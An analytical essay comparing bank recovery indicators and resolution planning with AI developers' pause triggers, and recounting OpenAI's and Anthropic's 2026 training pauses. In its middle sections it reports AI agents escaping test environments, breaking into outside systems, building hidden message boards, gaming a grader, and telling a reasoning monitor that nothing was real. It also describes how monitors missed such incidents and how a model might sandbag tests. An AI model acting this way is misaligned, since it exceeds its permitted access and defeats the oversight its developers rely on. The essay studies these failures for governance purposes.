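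Hill, who took charge of the FDIC in 2025, thought that rule reflected the "wrong lessons" from the crisis, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*. In April 2025 the FDIC waived the requirement to plan around a bridge bank, along with much of the analysis of hypothetical failures and the credibility test. Hill wants the FDIC to sell a failed bank over the weekend or, if no buyer appears, to be able to run it briefly.

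The FDIC kept the requirement that a bank be able to fill a virtual data room quickly. Potential buyers told the agency that they needed complete and current information, including internal risk reports and cash figures. A buyer who cannot check a bank's loans will offer less for them, and the insurance fund pays the difference. Hill similarly argues that the list of essential employees in a bank's plan is less useful than the ability to produce an accurate one on the day the bank fails. An AI developer's list of the people who can shut off a model would also go out of date.

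At the end of 2025 the FDIC outlined tests of how quickly banks can supply this information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). The FDIC has also worked on its own weaknesses, with a new model that compares bids in hours instead of days and a plan to relax the criteria for which banks may bid.

The June 2026 proposals would make the waivers permanent and have all covered banks file every three years. The deposit insurance discount Hill had suggested would be 0.5 basis points (0.005%) for a large bank that passed a data room test, and another 0.5 basis points for one that agreed to give the FDIC temporary access to its systems, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A bank whose premium is calculated on $200 billion would save $10 million a year from each reduction.

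The planning rule does not appear to be final. Comments closed on 31 August 2026, and *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), a November review of regulatory changes for the law firm DLA Piper, lists no final version. Under the proposal, the first new submissions would be due no earlier than 270 days after a final rule takes effect, according to KPMG (2026). The FDIC has excused banks from the filings due in October 2026.

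Data room tests address a problem the FDIC had in March 2023, and good writing is less help in passing them than in passing a credibility review. They would help less if no bank large enough wanted to buy, and potential bidders told the FDIC that a very short deadline is difficult in itself. A weekend sale worked for First Republic, but only after weeks of warning, which the FDIC did not have with SVB.

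SVB's failure weakens the case for the proposed $100 billion threshold. SVB had been exempt while its assets were between $50 billion and $100 billion, then grew so quickly that it failed with only one plan on file, which had not been reviewed. The proposal would restore that exemption. With filings only every three years, another fast-growing bank could reach $200 billion before the FDIC had tested whether the bank could fill a data room.

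## Recovery indicators and pause triggers in AI safety frameworks

Silicon Valley Bank closed two days after announcing that it needed new capital. Recovery indicators are meant to prompt a bank's managers to consider acting well before that point. An AI developer's pause trigger, which has a similar purpose, is a condition set in advance that requires the developer to stop, or consider stopping, training or deployment. Managers only have to consider acting when a bank breaches an indicator, whereas the best-known AI trigger began as a promise to stop.

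### How a bank's indicators work

Banks in the European Union choose their own indicators, within limits set by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that issues guidance to banks and their supervisors. The EBA's *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021) require every bank to track its capital, liquidity, profitability and asset quality. A bank must also track market signals and the wider economy, unless it persuades its supervisor that these are irrelevant to its business.

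Each numerical indicator has two levels. Managers use the first as an early warning that the bank is approaching the threshold, and the second marks the breach.

The bank has to set the threshold early enough to leave time for a response. A bank with few recovery options, or with options that need approval in several countries, should therefore set it earlier. Some options also become less useful as a crisis deepens. Raising capital, for instance, gets harder as a bank nears its legal minimum. The EBA revised its guidelines partly because banks had often set thresholds too close to the legal requirements or used only backward-looking indicators, so the warnings came too late.

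After breaching a recovery indicator, a bank has one business day to alert its board and at most one more to notify its supervisor. The board then assesses the situation and decides whether to act. If it acts, it sends the supervisor a plan with a timetable. If not, it must explain why and, where appropriate, show how the indicator can recover without special measures.

A bank that breaches a recovery indicator must record a decision on whether to use its recovery plan, but Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) lets it decide not to. The article also lets a bank use its plan when no indicator has been breached. The bank must report either decision without delay. The supervisor checks that the right people discussed the breach and that their reasons make sense, but leaves the choice to the bank.

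### A falling capital ratio

Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets and €27 billion of capital, and loses €0.5 billion a month. Its regulators want capital of at least 11% of risk-weighted assets, including buffers for bad times. The bank sets its early warning at 13% and its recovery threshold at 12%.

| Month | Capital, € billion | Capital ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
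| 0 | 27 | 13.5% | None |
| 2 | 26 | 13% | Early warning to managers |
| 6 | 24 | 12% | Breach: the board decides and the supervisor is told |
| 10 | 22 | 11% | No capital left above the requirement |

If the breach happens on a Monday, the board must know by Tuesday and the supervisor by Wednesday. The bank's main recovery option is to sell a business with €20 billion of risk-weighted assets, which takes six months. If the board starts at once, the sale closes in month 12, two months after the bank has used up its spare capital. With a threshold of 12.5%, the breach would have come in month 4 and the sale would have closed in month 10. A sale at book value would then have raised the ratio from 11% to about 12.2%. The right threshold therefore depends on how fast the bank is losing money and how long its remedies take.

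The board might also have a good reason to wait. For example, selling a healthy business would be a mistake if the losses came from a lawsuit that the bank has just settled. But if the board is merely hoping for better months, it has to say so in writing, and the supervisor can challenge that reasoning.

### The American reversal

In the United States, the OCC issued recovery planning guidelines in 2016 for banks it supervises that have at least $50 billion in assets, and raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. In October 2024 it lowered the threshold to $100 billion and told banks to test their plans. Thirteen months later it proposed abolishing the guidelines, and it abolished them in March 2026.

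In *Mitigating TBTF With Recovery Planning*, Hsu (2024), then acting head of the OCC, argued for the wider guidelines. He said that banks under stress do "too little too late", because managers often feel the urgency only after the best options are gone. Triggers make them discuss those options sooner. His example of a successful recovery measure was Barclays' 2009 sale of its asset management business, which raised $13.5 billion.

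Hsu also imagined a bank in trouble that opens its plan and finds that the only preparation was a slide presentation and a memo. The portfolios it meant to sell have changed, and it never arranged the credit lines it meant to use. He concluded that banks should prepare each option by identifying bidders and getting ready to fill a data room.

Under Gould, the OCC concluded the plans were not worth writing. In its final rule, the OCC (2026) called much of the documentation "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural" and so likely to be of little use in a real crisis. It said managers should respond to events as they unfold, that banks already watch for signs of stress, and that the paperwork distracted banks from larger financial risks. One supporter of the change called the guidelines duplicative.

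The OCC estimated that the 21 covered banks each spent about 32,000 hours on the guidelines, and that abolishing the guidelines would save about $20 million a year in total. That is about $1 million per bank, a modest saving for banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

Neither side had much evidence. The OCC relied on its supervisors' experience and judgement, and two commenters objected that it had published too little data. Hsu suggested that strong recovery planning might have mitigated the failures of SVB and Signature. But the OCC's guidelines covered only federally chartered banks and branches. Both banks had state charters, so the guidelines would not have applied to them whatever their size, and their failures do not show whether the guidelines worked.

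Credit Suisse is more informative, because its recovery plan relied on sale prices that it could not get. This supports the OCC's view that a bank cannot script its recovery in advance. That objection applies less to indicators, because a bank can measure a fall in its capital or cash without predicting the cause. The OCC could have dropped the long description of recovery options and kept the thresholds and the duty to report a breach. The choice of indicator would still matter, because a capital threshold might have given no warning of the run on Credit Suisse, which still had enough capital.

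### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was stricter than a bank's recovery indicator, because reaching a level without adequate safeguards was supposed to force a stop.

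Anthropic loosened parts of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* before it dropped the promise. The October 2024 version kept the rule against training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, but a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify them, so the ability became a "checkpoint" that prompted further testing. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said that if it could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels, which left room for measures short of a pause.

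Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model even if someone else has released one first.

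Anthropic's argument has some force, because a lone pause may do little to reduce the overall danger from AI if a rival is only a few months behind. But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, so none ever has to stop first. A pause also removes some risks from the developer's own model, such as the theft of its weights, whatever competitors do.

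### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, makes its commitments to delay depend on whether Anthropic or its competitors have a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI progress also meets the threshold if it doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If the effective computing power behind models normally grows 9-fold each year, at double the speed it would grow about 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years.

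Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

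Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, where commercial pressure would be greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Anthropic cannot measure a rival's unreleased model the way a bank can calculate its own capital ratio.

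Anthropic's current policy works more like a bank's recovery indicators than the 2023 version did. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than its published analyses cover, it must publish a new analysis within 30 days. Anthropic may continue as long as it gives its reasons, as a bank's board may after an indicator is breached.

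A bank has two business days to notify a supervisor, who can question its reasons. Anthropic takes longer to report, sets its own thresholds and judges its own explanations. It must obtain a full outside review only if its report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one. Critics learn more from a published report than they would from a confidential notice to a bank supervisor, but publication does not give anyone the power to reject Anthropic's explanation.

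Anthropic can pause even when no threshold requires it. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Amodei, called the delay a proactive step rather than a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

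### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and conditional pauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company must review whether its safeguards are adequate before the general release of a model at one of these levels.

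Both companies have since weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, as have Anthropic and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. It also reported that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

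In June 2026 Anthropic endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development if others verifiably did the same. OpenAI made a similar statement within days, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the pause described in these statements would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end the pause or who would decide. They may help governments negotiate an agreement, but a developer could not use them as a pause trigger because they are not tied to any test result.

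### How outsiders grade the triggers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

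Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The newness of the field can't fully explain the low scores, since other developers had already adopted better practices.

The findings most relevant to triggers concern vague language. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and did not say clearly who would make the final decision. With wording this vague, an outsider could not tell after a breach whether a developer had kept its word.

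Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appeared in a developer's framework, not how good it was or whether the developer followed it, so a company that scored 34% is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scored 17%. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and company survey responses collected up to 3 June 2026. Four of the indicators are about safety frameworks.

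| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The panel members chose their own weights, so the grades depend heavily on their judgement. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D− although neither had published a full framework, and the index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both still found that developers define their thresholds vaguely and do not make clear who decides. The index found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

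### An invented ladder for an AI developer

The table below shows what a set of bank-style indicators might look like for an AI developer. The measures, thresholds and deadlines are invented, and a real set would need much more evidence to support each number.

| Measure | Early warning | Breach | Deadline to alert the board's safety chair after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new simulated network attacks that the model completes without human help | 20% | 40% | One business day |
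| Score on laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons, as a share of specialists' average score | 60% | 90% | One business day |
| Expert hours needed to get round the safeguards on dangerous requests | Below 200 | Below 50 | Four hours |
| Serious attempts by the company's own AI agents to evade restrictions, per million tasks | 2 | 10 | Four hours |

After an early warning, the head of safety would tell the chief executive within one business day. After a breach, the person who runs the tests would alert the chair of the board's safety committee without going through the managers responsible for the product. The chair would have one more business day to notify an outside supervisor. The board would then have five business days to decide whether to pause, restrict the model or continue, and to record its reasons.

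The first two measures show how dangerous the model could be, and the third shows how well its safeguards work. The board should read them together, because a model that completes 45% of the attacks is less worrying if experts need 500 hours to bypass its safeguards than if they need 30. Stelling and colleagues recommend a similar pairing, in which a developer whose model reaches a risk threshold must meet a matching standard for its safeguards. The fourth measure covers harm that the developer's own systems might cause without any outside user.

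The ladder's one difference from the bank rules is that the developer could not give more people access to the model or start a larger training run until the board had recorded its decision. A bank can often repair a loss later by raising capital, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights, and waiting a few days would do it little harm by comparison.

### Gaming, noise and moving thresholds

A developer that runs its own tests can influence the results without falsifying anything. It can make too little effort to draw out what the model can do, train the model on tasks like those in the test, or hire weak experts to attack its safeguards. A company that monitors its agents less will also do better on the measure of agents' misbehaviour, because it will record fewer incidents. At Credit Suisse's parent bank, a permitted accounting choice similarly kept a capital ratio above the minimum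 for years.

An outside evaluator could reduce these problems by choosing the tasks and the experts. The ladder could also treat a late or missing result as a breach, and require the developer to monitor a fixed share of its agents' work. Self-assessment is still common. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of building an internal method that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic made this comparison itself (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). An automated tool of this kind could make the third measure much cheaper to run, but someone else would need to check how thoroughly the developer used it.

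Even an honestly run test can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose the developer runs 50 simulated attacks, and 20 successes (40%) count as a breach. A model with a true success rate of 36% would cross the threshold about one time in three, and one with a true rate of 45% would stay below it about one time in five. With 400 different attacks, these error rates would fall to about 5% and 2%, but building that many realistic attacks would be expensive.

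The early warning makes a missed breach less serious. A model with a true success rate of 45% would almost never score below 20%, so the warning would already have reached the chief executive. False alarms are also less disruptive when a breach forces a decision instead of a pause, so the developer can set a lower threshold. If every false alarm stopped training for months, managers would press for thresholds that the model was unlikely to reach. More tests would not help if the model worked out that it was being tested and deliberately performed badly.

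The hardest problem is that developers can revise a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times since adding it in October 2024. The July 2026 revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but progress from other sources slows enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The company says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its third level of security had to withstand, then activated that level for the first time later that month.

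Some of these revisions were probably improvements, since a first attempt to define automated research is unlikely to be the best one. Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons, so others can criticise them. But an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from a convenient adjustment when the company that would lose from a breach also writes the definition.

The EBA has a better rule, which requires a bank to explain any change to its thresholds and get its supervisor's agreement. When regulators temporarily relax capital requirements in a general crisis, the bank's thresholds do not loosen automatically, because warnings are most useful then. In the ladder, the outside supervisor would have to approve any looser threshold, and the developer could not request one for a model that had already reached an early warning.

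The same rule suggests an alternative to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. A competitor's weak safeguards may be a reason not to pause alone, but they don't justify removing the warning thresholds. Anthropic could have kept its earlier thresholds, dropped the automatic pause, and promised to tell an outside body within days why it was continuing.

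## The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their most advanced work in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in September. In most cases they were reacting to something their AI agents had done, not to a capability threshold in their safety frameworks. They halted training, testing and internal use of models, but not products already on sale. Although short, these halts are the closest frontier developers have come so far to testing in practice how they stop and restart work.

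### OpenAI in July and August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

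OpenAI first stopped a broad range of work, then resumed it piece by piece. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

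OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not give its start date. After the pause, smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead, but the largest planned RL run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

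OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. From then on, OpenAI could train and test Astra only in environments that met its strictest security standard. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move into such environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough to release it.

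Outsiders examined the July incident but not the restart. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises trying to understand what the agents had done, mostly between 7 and 13 July (METR, 2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after METR's report of 26 August, and its announcement did not mention any outside approval.

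### Anthropic in July and August

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its own testing.

Anthropic disclosed its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused outside partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for "several weeks". Anthropic gave no start dates for these pauses. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review,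 and others pending better software to detect escape attempts.

Anthropic's restart conditions, at least those for its partners, were more specific than OpenAI's. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the partner must use a sealed test environment and verify before each evaluation that the environment has no internet access. The partner should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision. It must also tell the model what is off limits and monitor the run continuously, so that it can end the run if the model goes out of bounds. An outsider could check whether a partner had done these things, which would be much harder with a condition such as "adequate security".

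*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 14 August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic's actual pauses were narrower than the one it had ruled out, so they did not contradict this statement. But by its own account, Anthropic halted some training even though its formal risk assessment did not call for a pause.

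Earlier, in February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to get high scores from its grader instead of doing its tasks properly. Developers save copies of a model during training, so Anthropic went back to one from before the problem and discarded three days of work. This probably sets a developer back less than any other recovery option, but more work is lost the longer the problem goes unnoticed.

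In April, Anthropic stopped making changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated each of those environments only after fixing it. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work.

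This preparation was serious, but it did not cover evaluations, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic acknowledged that it had overlooked them, "and third-party evaluations above all". Similarly, Credit Suisse's planners had prepared for capital losses, but the bank then faced a run.

### OpenAI in September

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause was wider than the August one because it also covered internal use of the frontier models. It ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

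The configuration error explains the pause better than the cause given in news reports at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after that disclosure, but counting back 11 days from 1 October gives a start of about 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped only some work on the 20th and widened the pause on the 25th, or it may have announced the whole pause five days late.

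When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could have used that condition to predict the restart or object to it. OpenAI's actions before restarting were more concrete. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted its networks further and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It says the agents found no trivial route to the internet that they could also have hidden from its monitors.

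*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI also stopped allowing frontier models to access the internet during training. This is the clearest of the restart terms because a model either has a connection or does not. OpenAI published its account on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. US bank supervisors accepted similar assurances from Citigroup in 2026, although they at least had the power to demand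 another test.

### The pauses and a bank's recovery plan

The table compares the pauses with a recovery plan under the European Union's rules.

| | Bank recovery plan | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, July–August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of a preset indicator | Hacking by agents; Astra's cyber capability | Unauthorised access during evaluations | Model reached the internet |
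| Scope | Options the bank prepared beforehand | RL on models meant for release; some Astra work; the largest RL run | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | RL and internal use of frontier models |
| What kept running | Critical functions | Some research, then smaller training runs | Lower-risk RL | Agents testing the defences |
| Condition for ending | Timetable sent to the supervisor | New safety and security requirements | New monitoring, partners' commitments, review of environments | Confidence in additional safeguards |
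| Outside check | Supervisor reviews the board's decision | METR and Redwood studied the incident | METR review agreed later | No outside approval reported |
| Length | Depends on the measures | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | "Several weeks" | 11 days |

The developers compare most favorably with banks on speed. In July, OpenAI shut down its training service the day it discovered the problem, whereas a bank that breaches an indicator may take two business days just to tell its board and supervisor. A developer can switch off a training run much more easily than a bank can sell a business.

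The pauses compare worst with bank recovery and resolution plans on telling outsiders. OpenAI announced its two-week pause four weeks after the July shutdown, and Anthropic disclosed its pauses a month after reporting the incidents. Neither company had a supervisor to notify, so both could have waited longer.

### What the companies had decided in advance

The clearest decision made in advance concerned Astra. OpenAI's safety framework already required sufficient safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level. This worked much like a bank's early warning, because OpenAI applied stricter security as soon as it thought Astra might be at that level, more than three weeks before it was certain.

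OpenAI had no comparable published trigger for an incident like the one in July, though it did have a general intention to stop. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in August that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. In a September post, OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it had acted on this commitment after the Hugging Face incident. Staff cannot determine from a commitment this general whether they have to stop on a particular day.

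OpenAI improvised much of the rest. It defined its new security requirements for research in the weeks after the July incident, and concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its existing framework. Anthropic also built its new monitoring and wrote its rules for partners after the incidents. In their posts about the summer pauses, neither company said who made the decision, whether the board was involved, or whether anyone had set the length at the start. Both may have had unpublished contingency plans.

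The frameworks were weakest on incidents. Most of their thresholds measure what a model can do, but an agent's actual behaviour set off all but one of these halts. An incident trigger might also have helped earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a report by a UN scientific panel, says that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A rule that staff must report any unexplained traffic to a senior person within a day would have applied even before anyone understood the traffic.

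OpenAI has since adopted something close to this. Its monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is stricter than the one for a bank's recovery indicators.

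An agent could still do a lot of damage in the hour these two steps might take. Anthropic's new software blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, then ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster, but it works only on behaviour the software recognises as suspicious. Both systems also rely on staff to take alerts seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left the environments in use for longer.

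OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This added demand is another reason to require a developer to monitor a fixed share of its agents' work.

### When it is safe to restart

OpenAI's experience shows how easily a developer can restart too soon. At one point the company rebuilt a service that its agents had misused and deleted the message board they had set up there, but it did not remove the behaviour that had produced the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

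The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. It is not clear whether the model that reached the internet belonged to that run. After weeks of work on network security, there was still a configuration error that a model could use. OpenAI contained the incident and described the access as limited, whereas in July its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the summer's work may have made the second failure smaller.

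Both companies tested their fixes by recreating the conditions of earlier incidents. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face hack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none. Anthropic simulated the most serious of its own incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two companies used different tests, so their figures can't be used to judge whose models behave better.

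Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A model that makes no attempt in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. Developers run such evaluations many thousands of times, and at that rate 10,000 runs would produce 300 attempts. The models may also behave differently in a simulation. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, but Claude Mythos 5 had said the same about its environment while attacking real systems.

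Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's repeated statements that nothing was real as true. Installing a monitor is therefore a weak condition for restarting, and a better one would be a test showing that the monitor catches the original incident.

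Neither company has said what result would be bad enough to keep training paused. Anthropic calls the 30% rate concerning but says it is hard to know how concerning. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had the same problem with Citigroup's derivatives test. A developer could avoid this problem by setting the pass mark before the next incident. For example, it could require 300 recreations with no attempts, which would suggest a true rate below about 1%.

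Lack of time is the main practical obstacle to an outside check. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information, so METR should learn more than it could in six days at OpenAI. But eight weeks is much longer than OpenAI's September pause, which lasted 11 days. An evaluator who starts after an incident will usually finish after training has resumed, unless the developer agrees to wait.

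In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Evaluators who already know the systems could prepare their tests in advance, much as the FDIC wants a bank's data room ready before the bank fails, and might then deliver a result within a short pause. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, evaluators could still only warn or publish, so the company could restart over their objections.

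## Withdrawing a widely used AI model

The pauses of 2026 mostly disrupted the developers' own researchers and testers. Withdrawing a model already on sale also disrupts people outside the company, who may have built their work around it. A bank failure poses a similar problem, so bank planners work out in advance which services must continue and what those services need.

### How authorities identify a critical function

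The FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) gives authorities a three-step test for identifying critical functions. They first assess how suddenly stopping the service would affect outsiders, including how many people rely on it, how soon they would suffer and whether the trouble would spread. They then check who else provides the service, whether those firms would want the extra customers and how long switching would take. Finally, they look at the bank's share of the market, because the same service may be critical at only some banks.

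A service that fails any step is not critical, and a stoppage that badly harms only a few customers generally does not count.

How soon the harm arrives matters a lot, and it varies between banking services. When a bank stops taking new deposits, savers can usually use another bank. If it freezes current accounts, customers cannot pay wages or bills that day. A company with a long-term loan already has its money, so it may not notice the bank's failure for months.

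A bank's critical functions may not be the services that earn the most. The *Guidance on the Critical Functions Report* from the EU's Single Resolution Board separates them from "core business lines", which matter for a bank's revenue, profit or franchise value. An AI developer would need the same distinction, because an old model that earns little might be running inside a hospital's software, while the developer's best-selling model might be easy to replace.

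### Operational continuity

Once authorities know which functions are critical, they identify the services those functions depend on. A bank's computer systems usually count as such services, but its central marketing department does not. For each service, the FSB wants a clear record of who provides and receives it, on what financial terms, whether the agreement stays valid if the bank fails, and who else could supply it. It also suggests ranking the services, because some can stop briefly without causing a critical function to fail.

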